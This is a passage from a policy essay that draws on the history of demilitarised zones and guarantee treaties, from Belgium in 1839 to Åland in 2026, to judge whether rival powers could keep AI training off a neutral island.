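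| Montreux and Georgia count as not demilitarised; Lausanne, Åland and Svalbard count as partial | 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 |

In the last row, the success rate is one in three with or without demilitarised territory, so the advantage disappears. The second row still shows an advantage, but a weak one. If the full successes were assigned at random among the 15 agreements, none would go to the four without demilitarised territory about one time in 39 under the article's scoring, and about one time in four under the second row's scoring. These odds are only a rough guide, because the agreements are not independent of one another.

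Scoring Åland and Svalbard as partial may be too harsh. Both are still demilitarised about a century after the treaties, and their status survived a world war, which most treaties have not done. But a return to compliance is less valuable with AI, because a power that trained a model on the island during a crisis would still have the model after closing the site.

The four successes that remain in the second row are also poor models for the island treaty. They are the settlements after the Second World War, the 1990 treaty on German unification, and the agreements on Kosovo and Georgia. The post-war settlements demilitarised parts of defeated countries, and Lippert believes they succeeded mostly for reasons other than arms control. In Kosovo, the agreement kept Yugoslav forces out of areas along the border while NATO's troops moved into the province. The post-war settlements and the Kosovo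 agreement are both closer to one-sided exclusion than to mutual exclusion.

The German treaty is a better precedent. It required Soviet troops to leave the former East Germany and barred other foreign troops from taking their place, so each side gave up a forward position the other would have feared. However, the parties signed it as the Cold War was ending, whereas A and B would be signing while still rivals. The treaty also allowed Germany to station its own forces in the area.

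The four agreements on the rivals' path also weren't all made between rivals in the usual sense. Lippert acknowledges that the Svalbard treaty's original great-power signatories were on good terms in 1920, but he counted it as a treaty between rivals because Germany and the Soviet Union joined later. All four agreements date from between the world wars, so they provide little evidence of how the United States and the Soviet Union, or Russia after it, would have treated such places.

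The sample is small even if every score is right. Four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the 22 agreements cover only nine of them. Two of the nine have only one case each, so a single borderline judgement can matter a lot. Lippert gave Lausanne 0.4 for delegation, just under the halfway mark that decides whether the condition counts as present. With a slightly higher score, Lausanne would no longer have fit the path.

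### Easy places and hard ones

Governments do not choose places to demilitarise at random. When rivals badly want to use a place, they may never agree to leave it alone, and a list of treaties leaves out failed negotiations. Downs and colleagues' point about undemanding treaties applies here too. Remote islands may stay demilitarised because governments have little interest in putting forces there.

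This cannot be the whole explanation. The Straits are the Black Sea's only outlet to the Mediterranean, and the Germans and the Allies thought Svalbard was worth fighting over. Even so, the value of using a zone seems to have mattered. Turkey and Germany had strong reasons to put their own troops back in the Straits and the Rhineland, and both zones lost their demilitarised status in 1936. Åland and Svalbard have kept theirs. Four zones are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the payoff table leaves out an important player, the host. A and B may both prefer an empty island while the host comes to want the data centre or the garrison for itself.

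Lippert's most puzzling result concerns Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk. In his article, all three have the same four conditions: great-power rivalry, demilitarised territory, extensive delegation and no national limits. Yet he scored Kosovo and Georgia as full successes and Minsk as a complete failure. He could have added another condition to separate them, but he kept the contradiction because he thought it was informative.

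His explanation is that Russia cared more about some of the three places than others. It may not have thought that the Kosovo agreement gave the United States a decisive advantage. In Georgia, it already controlled the territory it wanted. It may have regarded any loss of influence in Ukraine as a threat to its core security. He also considers the balance of strength, but this explains only part of the difference. NATO's decisive defeat of Yugoslavia discouraged any challenge in Kosovo, but Russia had the upper hand in both Georgia and Ukraine and later launched a full-scale war only in Ukraine.

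If Lippert is right, a place's value to each power matters more than the conditions he measured. That fits the payoff table, but he worked out these values after he knew the results, and anyone can say afterwards that a state must have cared more about the place where it fought. A proper test would need evidence of how much Russian leaders valued each place before the agreements held or failed.

The score for Georgia is also generous. Lippert notes that Russia broke several of the plan's terms on its forces in the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, where the European Union's monitors do not operate. He still counts the plan as a success because Georgia and Russia have not gone back to war. That test is reasonable for a ceasefire, which is meant to stop the fighting, but it would be wrong for the island, since A and B could remain at peace for decades while both ran AI laboratories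 there.

### Demilitarised zones after wars

A fair test of demilitarised zones would also consider how likely fighting was in each place anyway. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna did this for peace after wars between states in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003). She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at a given moment if it has lasted until then. After she allowed for factors including how decisively one side had won, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were, stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace. The terms that made a difference included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to settle disputes and explicit third-party guarantees.

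Her research on peacekeeping shows why such allowances matter. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, reports that almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that have fought each other since the Second World War have had international personnel deployed between them. She found that peacekeepers significantly improved the chances of lasting peace once she took into account that they tend to go where peace is most fragile. Another war eventually broke out in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers, and without this adjustment the risk looked much higher with them than without them.

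Selection therefore seems to work in opposite directions. Downs and colleagues think governments pick agreements that are easy to keep, whereas Fortna, in *Peace Time*, finds that states usually put more effort into the peace when it is hardest to maintain. Both can be true, because two armies that have just stopped fighting have to put their buffer zone where the front line is, while governments in peacetime can choose a remote island. Fortna's findings are good evidence that demilitarised zones can help in dangerous places, but they concern states that had fought each other, and A and B may never have done so.

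It is also uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to an AI ban. A ceasefire works because each side holds its fire as long as the other does. Fortna explains that it can collapse through a deliberate attack, fear of an attack that nobody intends, or an accident that sets off retaliation. A strip of empty land helps with all three. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), describes how such a zone stops former enemies from massing troops along a boundary and lowers the risk of incidents between them. Soldiers several kilometres apart are less likely to start shooting by mistake.

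A zone that kept out AI-guided drones and missile batteries might have much the same effect as an ordinary buffer zone. But a ban on training runs alone would gain little from distance, because moving data centres farther apart does not prevent armed clashes.

Other things peacekeepers do could be more useful to them. Fortna argues that a state only waiting for a chance to attack will be reluctant to accept intrusive observers, so accepting them is a sign of good faith and sending them away is a warning. In the island game, B's response to observers would give A better evidence about q, the chance that B is about to move in. If B admitted monitors to any of its sites near the island, A might lower its estimate from a half to a tenth and decide to stay out.

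Peacekeepers also give governments somewhere to take a complaint. Fortna points out that a leader who can lodge a formal protest has an option between ignoring an incident and answering with force. That option could help with the honest mistakes that make automatic retaliation dangerous. If B suspected that a civilian data centre on the island was being used for military work, it could ask a joint commission to investigate before deciding whether to abandon the treaty.

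A demilitarised zone may need support beyond arms limits to last. Lippert cites another of Fortna's conclusions, that agreements dealing only with arms control "do not help maintain the peace" and that third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and sustained diplomacy do more. A and B would be unwise to spend months negotiating the 10-megawatt limit and put off deciding how to handle complaints.

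## How guaranteed zones were broken

A joint commission could settle a good-faith dispute over a data centre on the invented island, but it could not stop a guarantor that had decided to break the agreement. Since the mid-nineteenth century, several guarantors have broken agreements they had guaranteed, usually openly. Russia renounced the limits on its Black Sea fleet in 1870, Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and Turkey landed an army on Cyprus in 1974.

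These places differed in status. The treaties barred most military installations from Luxembourg, the Rhineland and the Black Sea coast. Belgium was an armed neutral, and Cyprus was a new state whose independence and constitution three other powers had guaranteed.

### Belgium and Luxembourg

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and a treaty of April 1839 settled its status. The seventh article, as reproduced in *Primary Documents*, made Belgium an "Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and required it to observe that neutrality towards all other states. Mowat (1916), in *Select Treaties and Documents*, traces the guarantee to the second article of the main treaty, in which Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia placed the settlement under their protection.

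Luxembourg had been neutral and unfortified since the treaty of 1867. At the treaty's 150th anniversary, Prime Minister Xavier Bettel described the collective guarantee as following the Belgian model (*Discours de Xavier Bettel*, 2017), but the British government insisted in 1867 that it was much weaker than Belgium's.

By about 1905 the German general staff planned to attack France through Belgium. France had fortified its border with Germany, and the planners wanted to defeat the French before the slower Russian army was ready. Other governments suspected this. According to *The Neutralization of States* (Littell, 1920), people sensed soon after 1870 that another Franco-German war would not spare neutral states, although German officials kept promising that they would be spared. In 1906 British and Belgian officers discussed how British troops could land if Germany invaded Belgium.

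On 31 July 1914 Britain asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgium's neutrality. France said yes, and Germany declined to commit itself. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, supposedly to protect railways that Germany ran there. That evening the German minister in Brussels delivered a note giving Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army through. Germany claimed that France was about to advance through Belgium, and offered to respect the kingdom's independence, pay for any damage and leave when peace came. Belgium refused the next morning. German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night.

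At first, Germany hardly tried to defend the invasion legally. Littell quotes the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, telling the Belgian minister that Germany had nothing to reproach Belgium with. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg admitted in parliament that the invasion was "a breach of international law" and pleaded necessity. After finding papers about the 1906 talks in Brussels, Germany argued that Belgium had already compromised its neutrality through its dealings with Britain. Littell answers that Germany could not have acted on papers it had not yet seen, and that the British help they described would come only if Germany invaded first.

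Belgium could put up more resistance than Luxembourg. Luxembourg had a few hundred soldiers and gendarmes and no fortress, so German troops occupied it within a day and its government could only protest. Belgium had forts at Liège and a field army of more than 100,000, so Germany had to get its consent or fight. Germany's request for consent gave Belgium a chance to refuse publicly and appeal to the other guarantors. Belgium's army did not prevent the invasion, but it kept Germany from passing the invasion off as a precaution about railways.

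Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium but took no separate action to defend Luxembourg. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had asked for advice on the 1867 treaty. *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes his conclusion that no signatory had to defend Luxembourg unless all of them did. That could not happen, because Germany and its ally Austria-Hungary were both signatories.

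Grey was following Derby's interpretation from 47 years earlier, under which a breach by one guarantor released the others. According to Hansard, when Derby defended it on 20 June 1867, Earl Granville replied that if Derby was right, some of Europe's most distinguished diplomats had been thoroughly mystified, because Prussia had been ready to fight France rather than do without the guarantee.

Even Derby's own foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, put it differently. The Spectator quoted him as saying that the signatories might all have to act together after a violation. Hansard for 4 July records the Duke of Argyll raising a case between these two readings. If one power broke the treaty and all the rest called on Britain to join them, he thought Britain would have a legal duty to do so.

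Littell thinks Derby was wrong. He argues that in private law people add a collective guarantee to make a promise stronger, and that a British promise merely to keep out of Luxembourg would have been pointless because British troops could hardly have reached it anyway. This is a good argument about what Prussia thought it was getting. But Derby openly said that his government wanted the weaker promise because Britain did not have the soldiers to enforce the treaty on the continent by itself. The vague clause did at least let both sides sign, Prussia withdrew its garrison, and the war widely expected in 1867 did not break out.

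The treaties' wording probably did not decide what Britain did in 1914. On 29 July the cabinet concluded that Britain's response to a German invasion of Belgium would be a matter of policy more than of legal obligation. Littell notes that Grey's main appeal to the House of Commons rested on the danger to Britain if Germany controlled the Belgian and French coasts. Luxembourg has no coast, so Britain would have had far more reason to fight for Belgium even if the 1839 Belgian treaty and the 1867 Luxembourg treaty had swapped wording. The stronger guarantee was valuable because it made it easier to win over a divided cabinet and public, but Britain already had an interest in defending Belgium.

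Germany's opponents also broke such promises during the war. Graham records that British and French forces violated the neutrality of the Congo basin in mid-August 1914, although Belgium, which governed much of it, wanted to keep the war out. At the end of 1915 the Allies occupied the neutralised Greek island of Corfu, over Greece's protests, to shelter what remained of the Serbian army. Also in 1915, a British cruiser seized a Norwegian ship in the Straits of Magellan, which Argentina and Chile had declared neutral "forever". None of these violations was comparable to the invasion of Belgium, but they suggest that in a great war even governments fighting in the name of treaties will set aside those that hinder them.

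### The Black Sea clauses

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in March 1856, opened the Black Sea to merchant ships of every nation and closed it to warships. Russia and Turkey agreed to keep no naval arsenals on its coast. A separate convention allowed each of them six steamships of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels for policing. Britain, France and Austria also separately promised to treat any breach as a cause for war, the promise Derby cited in 1867. No other promise discussed here had stronger formal backing.

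Russia waited until two of those three powers could not act on it. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and captured the French emperor and one of his armies in September 1870. While the Germans were besieging Paris, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, sent the other governments a circular, dated 31 October, announcing that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the limits on its Black Sea forces.

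His legal excuse was that others had already broken the treaty. Foreign warships had entered the Black Sea, he said, and the two principalities that the 1856 settlement had meant to keep apart had united to become Romania. He also complained that the clauses were unequal, because Turkey could keep a fleet just outside, in the straits and the Mediterranean, and sail it in, while Russia's other fleets were thousands of kilometres away. The violations he listed were minor, but his point about geography was fair. An AI ban beside a strait would have the same flaw if A could base its drones a short flight from the zone and B could not.

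Russia announced this breach before building anything, so nobody had to detect it. Britain objected mainly to the method. France was fighting for survival, Austria would not fight Russia over ships, and Prussia wanted Russian goodwill, so a conference met in London in January 1871. It first declared that no power can release itself from a treaty without the consent of the others, and the other powers then consented. Mowat dates the new treaty to 13 March 1871 and lists Britain, Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey as signatories. The treaty removed the limits, and in return the sultan gained more freedom to admit friendly warships through the straits in peacetime.

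Graham is right that nobody did anything to enforce the neutralisation, but Russia had kept to it for 14 years, while the coalition that imposed it might still have fought. Once free of it, Russia did not rush to rebuild, and it still had almost no battle fleet in the Black Sea when it went to war with Turkey in 1877. It seems to have wanted an end to a humiliation, and the option of a fleet, more than the ships themselves. Penalties that only make a forbidden site expensive to use would do little to deter a government with that motive.

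### The Rhineland and Locarno

The Versailles treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to have fortifications or troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. The ban covered manoeuvres and temporary deployments, and the treaty classed any violation as a hostile act against the signatories. Germany had no real choice about these terms in 1919, but it accepted them freely at Locarno in 1925. In the first article of the Locarno treaty, which *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* reproduces, Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy undertook to guarantee the settlement "collectively and severally". By using both adverbs, they avoided the argument of 1867.

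Under the Locarno treaties, a guarantor had to help at once only if it judged that a breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that troops gathering in the zone made immediate action necessary. Any other breach had to go first to the Council of the League of Nations. The clause was much easier to apply to an army massing to attack France than to soldiers who marched into German towns, moved into barracks and announced that they wanted peace.

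By early 1936 the guarantors were no longer united. Britain and France were supporting League sanctions against Italy over its invasion of Ethiopia, so nobody expected Italian help. Germany had reintroduced conscription in 1935, and French diplomats and intelligence officers had warned that it might move into the zone. In February the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, suggested to his colleagues that Britain and France give up the zone in negotiations while they could still get something in return.

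On Saturday 7 March, as German troops marched into the zone, the German foreign minister informed the other powers' ambassadors. About 20,000 soldiers joined armed police already in the zone, and three battalions went on to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken near the western border. Germany's excuse was that France's new pact with the Soviet Union was incompatible with Locarno and had therefore ended it. The other guarantors had already rejected this argument in 1935, and Germany refused an invitation to put it to the international court at The Hague.

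France could have acted alone, since its army was still stronger than Germany's, but that army was organised to defend the frontier and had no force ready for a quick advance. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told ministers that a serious operation would require mobilisation. His staff also put German strength in the zone at nearly 300,000, a figure that included large numbers of paramilitaries. The caretaker government faced an election in a few weeks, and mobilising would have been expensive when the franc was already weak. Ministers would not take the risk without Britain.

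Britain did not want to take military action. It had few troops to send, much of its public saw nothing outrageous in Germans occupying their own territory, and its ministers hoped to use the crisis to begin talks on a wider settlement. The British and French governments could therefore each cite the other's caution as a reason for their own. On 19 March the League Council found that Germany had broken the Versailles and Locarno treaties, but it imposed no penalty.

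The German troops seem to have had orders to fight as they withdrew. The common claim that they would have fled at the first sign of resistance rests largely on what Hitler and his generals said afterwards. The French therefore had some reason to fear a real war, though not against 300,000 men. Responding was difficult because the reoccupation did no immediate harm to anyone, while a response would have placed an immediate burden on France. The harm came later, when German fortifications near the border made it harder for France to help its allies in eastern Europe. A military AI team that moved onto the island and threatened nobody would put B in much the same position.

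Belgium returned to neutrality. According to the editorial notes of the US State Department's Office of the Historian, it obtained a release from its Locarno obligations in April 1937. Germany affirmed Belgium's inviolability that October but invaded on 10 May 1940, according to the same notes.

### The Cyprus guarantee

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960. Greek Cypriots made up about four-fifths of the population, and most had wanted union with Greece, while many Turkish Cypriots and the Turkish government favoured partition. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus promised to preserve its independence and constitution and not to join any other state. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed this and promised to prohibit any activity on their part aimed at union or partition. Of these cases, the treaty is the closest to an agreement between A and B, because Greece and Turkey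 were rivals and each gave up the outcome it would have preferred.

Its fourth article required the three guarantors to consult each other after a breach. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

The Cypriot constitution broke down in fighting between the Greek and Turkish communities at the end of 1963. Greece secretly sent thousands of troops to the island, far more than the 950 that a companion treaty allowed. In June 1964 Turkey was preparing to invade when President Lyndon Johnson warned its prime minister that NATO might not protect Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. Turkey held back, and American mediation helped to prevent another invasion in 1967, although the United States was not a guarantor.

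On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens organised a coup in Cyprus through the Greek officers who led the island's National Guard. The plotters replaced President Makarios with a supporter of union with Greece and announced the coup on the radio within hours. Two days later the Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action. Britain declined, although it had troops and two sovereign bases on Cyprus. Turkey landed troops on 20 July, citing Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee.

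The legal dispute is over whether "action" includes military action. Turkey's supporters say it must, because a state needs no special right to protest or impose sanctions. Greek Cypriot lawyers answer that the UN Charter forbids force against a state's independence and overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Reasonable lawyers can disagree about the first landing, which came five days after another guarantor had overthrown the government. But within days both the regime in Athens and its nominee in Cyprus had fallen. On 14 August, when talks in Geneva broke down, Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. It did not restore the constitution of 1960, and its troops never left. That offensive is very hard to reconcile with the treaty's "sole aim" condition.

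The wording had made Turkey both a party to the dispute and an enforcer. It also allowed Britain, the guarantor with the least at stake, to act but required it only to consult. If the island treaty allowed B to respond to a violation by sending its own engineers, any breach by A, real or invented, would give B a legal reason to enter. The parties would do better to impose penalties outside the zone, for example on trade or access to chips.

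### Detection, will and wording

| Case | Did the others know in time? | Did they respond? | Was the wording at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea, 1870 | Yes, Russia announced it | They held a conference and agreed | No |
| Belgium, 1914 | Yes | Britain went to war | No |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | Yes | Not for Luxembourg's sake | Yes |
| Rhineland, 1936 | Yes | They condemned it | In part |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Yes | Britain refused joint action, and Turkey invaded | Yes |

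All of these breaches were detected, and better inspection would not have saved any of the zones. This is partly because armies and fleets are hard to hide, and partly because breaches that nobody noticed don't become famous. A hidden training run might well escape notice, but the Rhineland shows that a violator may not need to hide if the other side has no response it is willing to carry out.

In the Black Sea and the Rhineland, at least one other power had clear grounds to respond but lacked the will. In Luxembourg and Cyprus, the wording of the guarantees was more to blame. Luxembourg's guarantee excused the other guarantors from acting, and Cyprus's gave one guarantor an excuse to invade.

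Belgium in 1914 does not fit any of the three headings. The promise was clear, everyone saw the violation at once, and Britain responded within a day. Germany invaded anyway because its leaders were counting on a quick victory. When a violator expects that, the compliance condition fails however fast the others respond. Britain might have deterred Germany by committing earlier, since Bethmann-Hollweg seemed astonished that it would fight over what he called a scrap of paper. But the German army's whole plan depended on the Belgian roads, so it would have been very reluctant to change course in the last days of July.

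These cases give the sceptics considerable support. Russia and Germany kept their promises while the other powers were strong and united, and dropped them, in 1870 and 1936 respectively, when they were not. Both had made their promises after losing a war, and both promises restricted what they could do on their own land or coast. Neither condition would apply to the island, which belongs to neither A nor B.

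Belgium was also a third country between the rivals, but its record gives the sceptics much less support. All five guarantors respected its neutrality for 75 years after 1839, even though Germany and France were enemies for much of that time and fought a war near its border in 1870.

That war severely strained the guarantee. In July 1870 Bismarck published a draft treaty from a few years earlier, under which Prussia would have helped France acquire Belgium. The British prime minister, William Gladstone, therefore had to worry that the two enemies might at some point make a deal at Belgium's expense. His government offered them matching treaties. The French version, published in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, provided that if German armies violated Belgium's neutrality, Britain would use its army and navy to help France defend it. The Prussian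 version promised Prussia the same help if French armies did so. Britain would take no part in the war outside Belgium. Both treaties would expire a year after the peace, leaving only the 1839 guarantee in force.

Critics in the Commons scorned the new treaty. According to Hansard for 10 August, Ralph Osborne called it superfluous if the old one was worth anything, and mocked fighting a war in Belgium on "the homœopathic principle" while leaving the enemy alone elsewhere. He also asked what would happen if both armies marched in. Gladstone replied only that he relied on their good faith. But he explained that under the 1839 guarantee Britain might have had to act with no assurance of support, while under the new treaties it could count on one side as an ally if the other invaded Belgium. Gladstone also refused to accept that a guarantee binds a state regardless of its circumstances, which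 may explain why he wanted a new promise with a definite plan behind it.

Both armies stayed out of Belgium, even when the Germans trapped a French army at Sedan, about ten kilometres from the border, and it surrendered at the start of September. Luxembourg's neutrality also survived, though Bismarck threatened in December to stop respecting it, saying Luxembourg had been helping the French. Austria's chancellor, Count Beust, replied that all the signatories had to judge such a charge together, not one belligerent alone. The collective guarantee thus gave Austria grounds to object, though Derby had made so little of it.

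Sceptics can argue, probably rightly, that France and Prussia complied in 1870 only because invading Belgium would have brought Britain into the war against them. This fits their general rule that rivals comply only while a breach is not worthwhile. It does not support their expectation that a breach will soon become worthwhile, because Britain, a third power, deliberately changed the calculation during the war with a fairly small promise. The rule is also hard to test if the only evidence that a breach was not worthwhile is that nobody committed one.

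A and B are the island treaty's only guarantors, so no third state plays the role Britain did. They could look for one, such as a state that supplies equipment both need for their data centres. It might promise in advance to stop supplying whichever of them broke the agreement. The threat would be more credible if, like Gladstone's, it was limited and the same for both.

On 31 July 1914, Britain asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality, as it had in 1870, but this time it failed to protect Belgium. In 1870 Prussia could invade France directly and gained little from going through Belgium. By 1914 French fortresses had made the direct route much harder, so Germany wanted the Belgian route enough to accept a war with Britain, even though the treaty had not changed. Similarly, a power that has little use for a restricted island today could decide to break an AI agreement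 to use it if electricity ran short at home.

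## Whether the right to defend a zone helps it survive

In August 1914 Germany invaded both Belgium, which had an army and forts, and Luxembourg, which had almost no army and posed no threat. Anyone drafting a treaty to keep two rivals out of a territory still has to decide whether somebody may defend it, and there are good arguments both ways.

The vacuum argument is that an undefended zone invites seizure. The first power to land can take it with almost no fighting, and the other then has to fight to get it back. When Finland applied to join NATO in 2022, some people in Finnish defence circles called Åland a potential "military vacuum", though nordics.info says they gave no evidence that this made Finland less safe. The provocation argument is that guns in a demilitarised zone give a rival an excuse to call the agreement dead and send in its own forces. Whoever captures a fort can also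 use it.

Both effects appear in the island game described earlier, in which A loses 6 if B has a site there alone, 1 if A moves in alone and 4 if both do. A stays out as long as it puts the chance of B's coming, q, below one third. Suppose the host now acquires defences that add s to the cost of moving in, for either power. Staying out still brings A −6q, while moving in brings −(1 + s) − 3q, so A should stay out when:

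q < (1 + s) / 3

If s is 1, the threshold for A to move in rises from one third to two thirds, which makes the island safer. But A may suspect that the host is preparing the island for B. If the new defences raise A's estimate of q from a quarter to three quarters, A moves in, though it would have left the unarmed island alone. Defences are therefore dangerous when they alarm a rival but are too weak to stop it. If s were above 2, A would stay out however suspicious it was.

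### Åland

In 1854, during the Crimean War, British and French troops blew up a fortress that Russia was building on Åland. In the convention of 1856, often called the Åland servitude, Russia declared that it would not fortify the islands or keep any military or naval establishment there. The convention did not mention defence. According to Gardberg's *Åland Islands* (1995), a study for Finland's National Defence College, it covered only the land and left the surrounding sea open to warships.

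In the spring of 1915 Russia expected a German landing and began to fortify the islands despite the convention. It informed Sweden as well as Britain and France, the only other signatories and by then its allies. Within two years it had built ten coastal batteries, and by 1917 it had 7,000 or 8,000 men there, among at most 20,000 inhabitants. Russia's fear of Germany was reasonable, but its refusal to promise to honour the convention after the war alarmed the Swedes. Swedish troops landed in February 1918 and German troops in March, both during the Finnish civil war. A joint commission of Finns, Swedes and Germans supervised the destruction of the forts in 1919.

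Ten states then signed a much more careful convention in 1921. It forbade bases, armed forces and the manufacture of arms in the zone, and declared the islands neutral in wartime. It also gave Finland, the host, limited means of defence. In peacetime Finland could send in one or two light warships from time to time, more ships in special circumstances up to a total of 6,000 tons, and troops if it needed them to keep order. In a war affecting the Baltic it could lay mines. Under Article 7, if a sudden attack endangers the zone's neutrality, Finland "shall take the necessary measures" to repel the aggressor until the other signatories can intervene.

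That intervention required a unanimous vote of the League of Nations council, not counting the accused state. If the council was not unanimous, a two-thirds majority could authorise each signatory to act. The League no longer exists, so Finland's own duty to defend the islands is the part of Article 7 that still works.

Gardberg finds it paradoxical that the treaties expect Finland to defend Åland but prevent it from preparing the defence there. Article 7 applies only once an attack has begun. When an attack is merely threatened, Finland is entitled only to the ships, the mines and the troops for keeping order. An aggressor who attacked early in a crisis could therefore take the islands with a fraction of the force needed to overcome an organised defence. Gardberg thinks Finland could ease the problem by storing equipment on the islands in advance, and he does not expect this to upset the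 balance in the Baltic.

In January 1939, Finland and Sweden tried to solve the same problem with the Stockholm Plan, under which they would defend the islands together and Finland would fortify the southern ones. The 1921 signatories did not object, but the Soviet Union, which had not been invited to sign in 1921, did. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the worst outcome would be for an enemy, meaning Germany, to occupy the islands after they had been fortified. Sweden put the plan on hold. Gardberg thinks the Soviet Union also wanted to isolate Finland, but the fear Molotov stated is the same as the one in the island game.

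When the Soviet Union attacked Finland at the end of November 1939, Finland sent troops to Åland, and it kept them there after the peace of March 1940. The Soviet government complained that the garrison was aimed at the Soviet Union and demanded that Finland either demilitarise the islands or let Soviet forces share in defending them. Finland chose to demilitarise them, in a treaty of October 1940 that also barred it from making the islands available to foreign forces.

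The Soviet Baltic Fleet was preparing detailed plans to invade Åland that same autumn, so this is weaker support for the provocation argument than it might seem. Germany had its own plans from the spring of 1939 until the autumn of 1944, but neither country carried them out. Gardberg suggests that Moscow held back to avoid offending Germany, then its partner, and that Germany gave up its last plan mainly because it feared Sweden's reaction, although Finland had also strengthened the garrison by then. A state with a strong interest in the islands seems to have protected them better than any treaty clause did, much as Britain protected Belgium in 1870.

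On the night Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Finland shipped 5,000 men and 69 guns to Åland, explaining that a war was affecting the Baltic. The convention allowed mines and strictly necessary naval measures in such a war, but sending 5,000 soldiers is hard to justify on those grounds. No signatory protested. The armistice of 1944 brought the 1940 treaty back into force, and the peace treaty of 1947 confirmed that the islands would stay demilitarised. Gardberg believes this suited Sweden and the Western powers, which expected Finland to fall under Soviet influence and preferred the islands unfortified to having Soviet forts there.

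Since the 1980s Finns have disagreed mostly about how to defend Åland. *Åland's demilitarisation and neutralisation at the end of the Cold War, 1988–1995* (Poullie 2015) describes how the islands' authorities argued that the best way was to defend Åland's demilitarised and neutralised status, while military leaders wanted to be ready to fight for the islands. When senior officers called for a review in about 1992, Finnish ministers, Swedish politicians and the Russian ambassador all rejected the idea.

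Finland's entry into NATO in April 2023 did not change the Åland treaties. The foreign ministry says the treaties are compatible with the alliance's mutual defence clause, because Finland already has a duty to defend the islands and nothing requires allied troops to be there beforehand. The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* notes that the defence agreement between Finland and the United States lists fifteen sites for American use, none of them on Åland.

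The debate over Åland's demilitarisation has intensified since 2025. Late that year Daniel Forsell, a major on the general staff, proposed in a thesis at the National Defence University that Finland end the older conventions by agreement with their signatories and then denounce the 1940 treaty by itself, accepting the political consequences. In March 2026 the chair of the youth wing of the National Coalition, the prime minister's party, called for an end to demilitarisation and said the moment was favourable, according to Schauman's *Ahvenanmaan demilitarisointi purettava* (2026). An editorial in Maaseudun Tulevaisuus, *Ahvenanmaalla riittää aseita ja puolustustahtoa, mutta yksi asia puuttuu*, complained that the province had rights without duties. It cited a survey in which two thirds of Ålanders said they would take up arms to defend the islands, where the rules forbid even voluntary defence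 training.

Most Ålanders disagree. In a March poll reported by The Northern Voices, 73 per cent wanted to keep demilitarisation, whereas polls of mainland Finns, mostly from 2022, found a majority open to ending it. President Alexander Stubb said in March that he was confident the islands could be defended in a crisis. In June the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, declared their support for the status in Ålandstidningen's *SDP står starkt bakom demilitariseringen* (2026). In August, Nya Åland's *Professor* reported an American professor's argument that fortifying the islands would be a considerable diplomatic burden and would improve their defence only marginally.

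The professor's judgement seems right for now. With Finland and Sweden both in NATO, friendly forces can reach Åland quickly from either side, so a permanent garrison would add less than it would have in 1939. It would also support a story Moscow already tells, as when Russian state television asked in August 2024 why Finns "dream of militarising Åland". The case for a garrison would be stronger if the danger were the one that worried Gardberg, a surprise landing that succeeded within hours.

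Finland is also seeking ways to protect Åland without soldiers. In November 2026 its government proposed urgent changes to Åland's autonomy law that would let the state redeem, or compulsorily buy, properties there for security reasons, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). A host could use a similar power against a data centre whose real owner was one of the rivals, and a treaty banning troops or forts would not prevent it.

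### Svalbard

The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 has no counterpart to Åland's Article 7. Its Article 9 bans naval bases, fortifications and warlike use, but does not specify what Norway may do if Svalbard is attacked.

Both sides used the islands in the Second World War. In 1941 an Allied force evacuated the Norwegian and Soviet miners and burned the coal stocks. Germany then set up weather stations, because Arctic readings improved its forecasts for Europe and for the convoy routes to Russia. Norwegian troops landed in 1942, and in September 1943 the German battleships *Tirpitz* and *Scharnhorst* attacked the settlements. The last German weather crew surrendered in September 1945, four months after the rest of the German forces. A ban on forts would not have covered a few men with instruments and a radio, even though their work was valuable enough to justify sending battleships to protect or destroy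 it. A small AI installation could also be militarily valuable without falling under such a ban.

On 12 November 1944 Molotov demanded that Norway declare the treaty void and govern the archipelago jointly with the Soviet Union. According to Gustafsson, Norway tried to keep the initiative by drafting a declaration in April 1945 that would have made a joint defence possible. In February 1947 the Norwegian parliament rejected the idea, mostly because it wanted Norway to stay out of alliances and act as a bridge between East and West. That July Norway withdrew its last 26 soldiers from the islands to avoid drawing Soviet attention. The Soviet government dropped the matter. The historian Sven Holtsmark, whom Gustafsson cites, attributes its restraint mainly to the fear that seizing a position on Svalbard would strengthen the American case for bases in Iceland and Greenland.

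The right to defend the islands had thus served as an argument for letting a great power in. Sweden and Finland had made a similar argument about Åland in 1939, and Molotov replied that if Sweden could help defend those islands, the Soviet Union should be able to as well. If the island treaty let either power help the host defend itself, both would have a reason to ask for a base.

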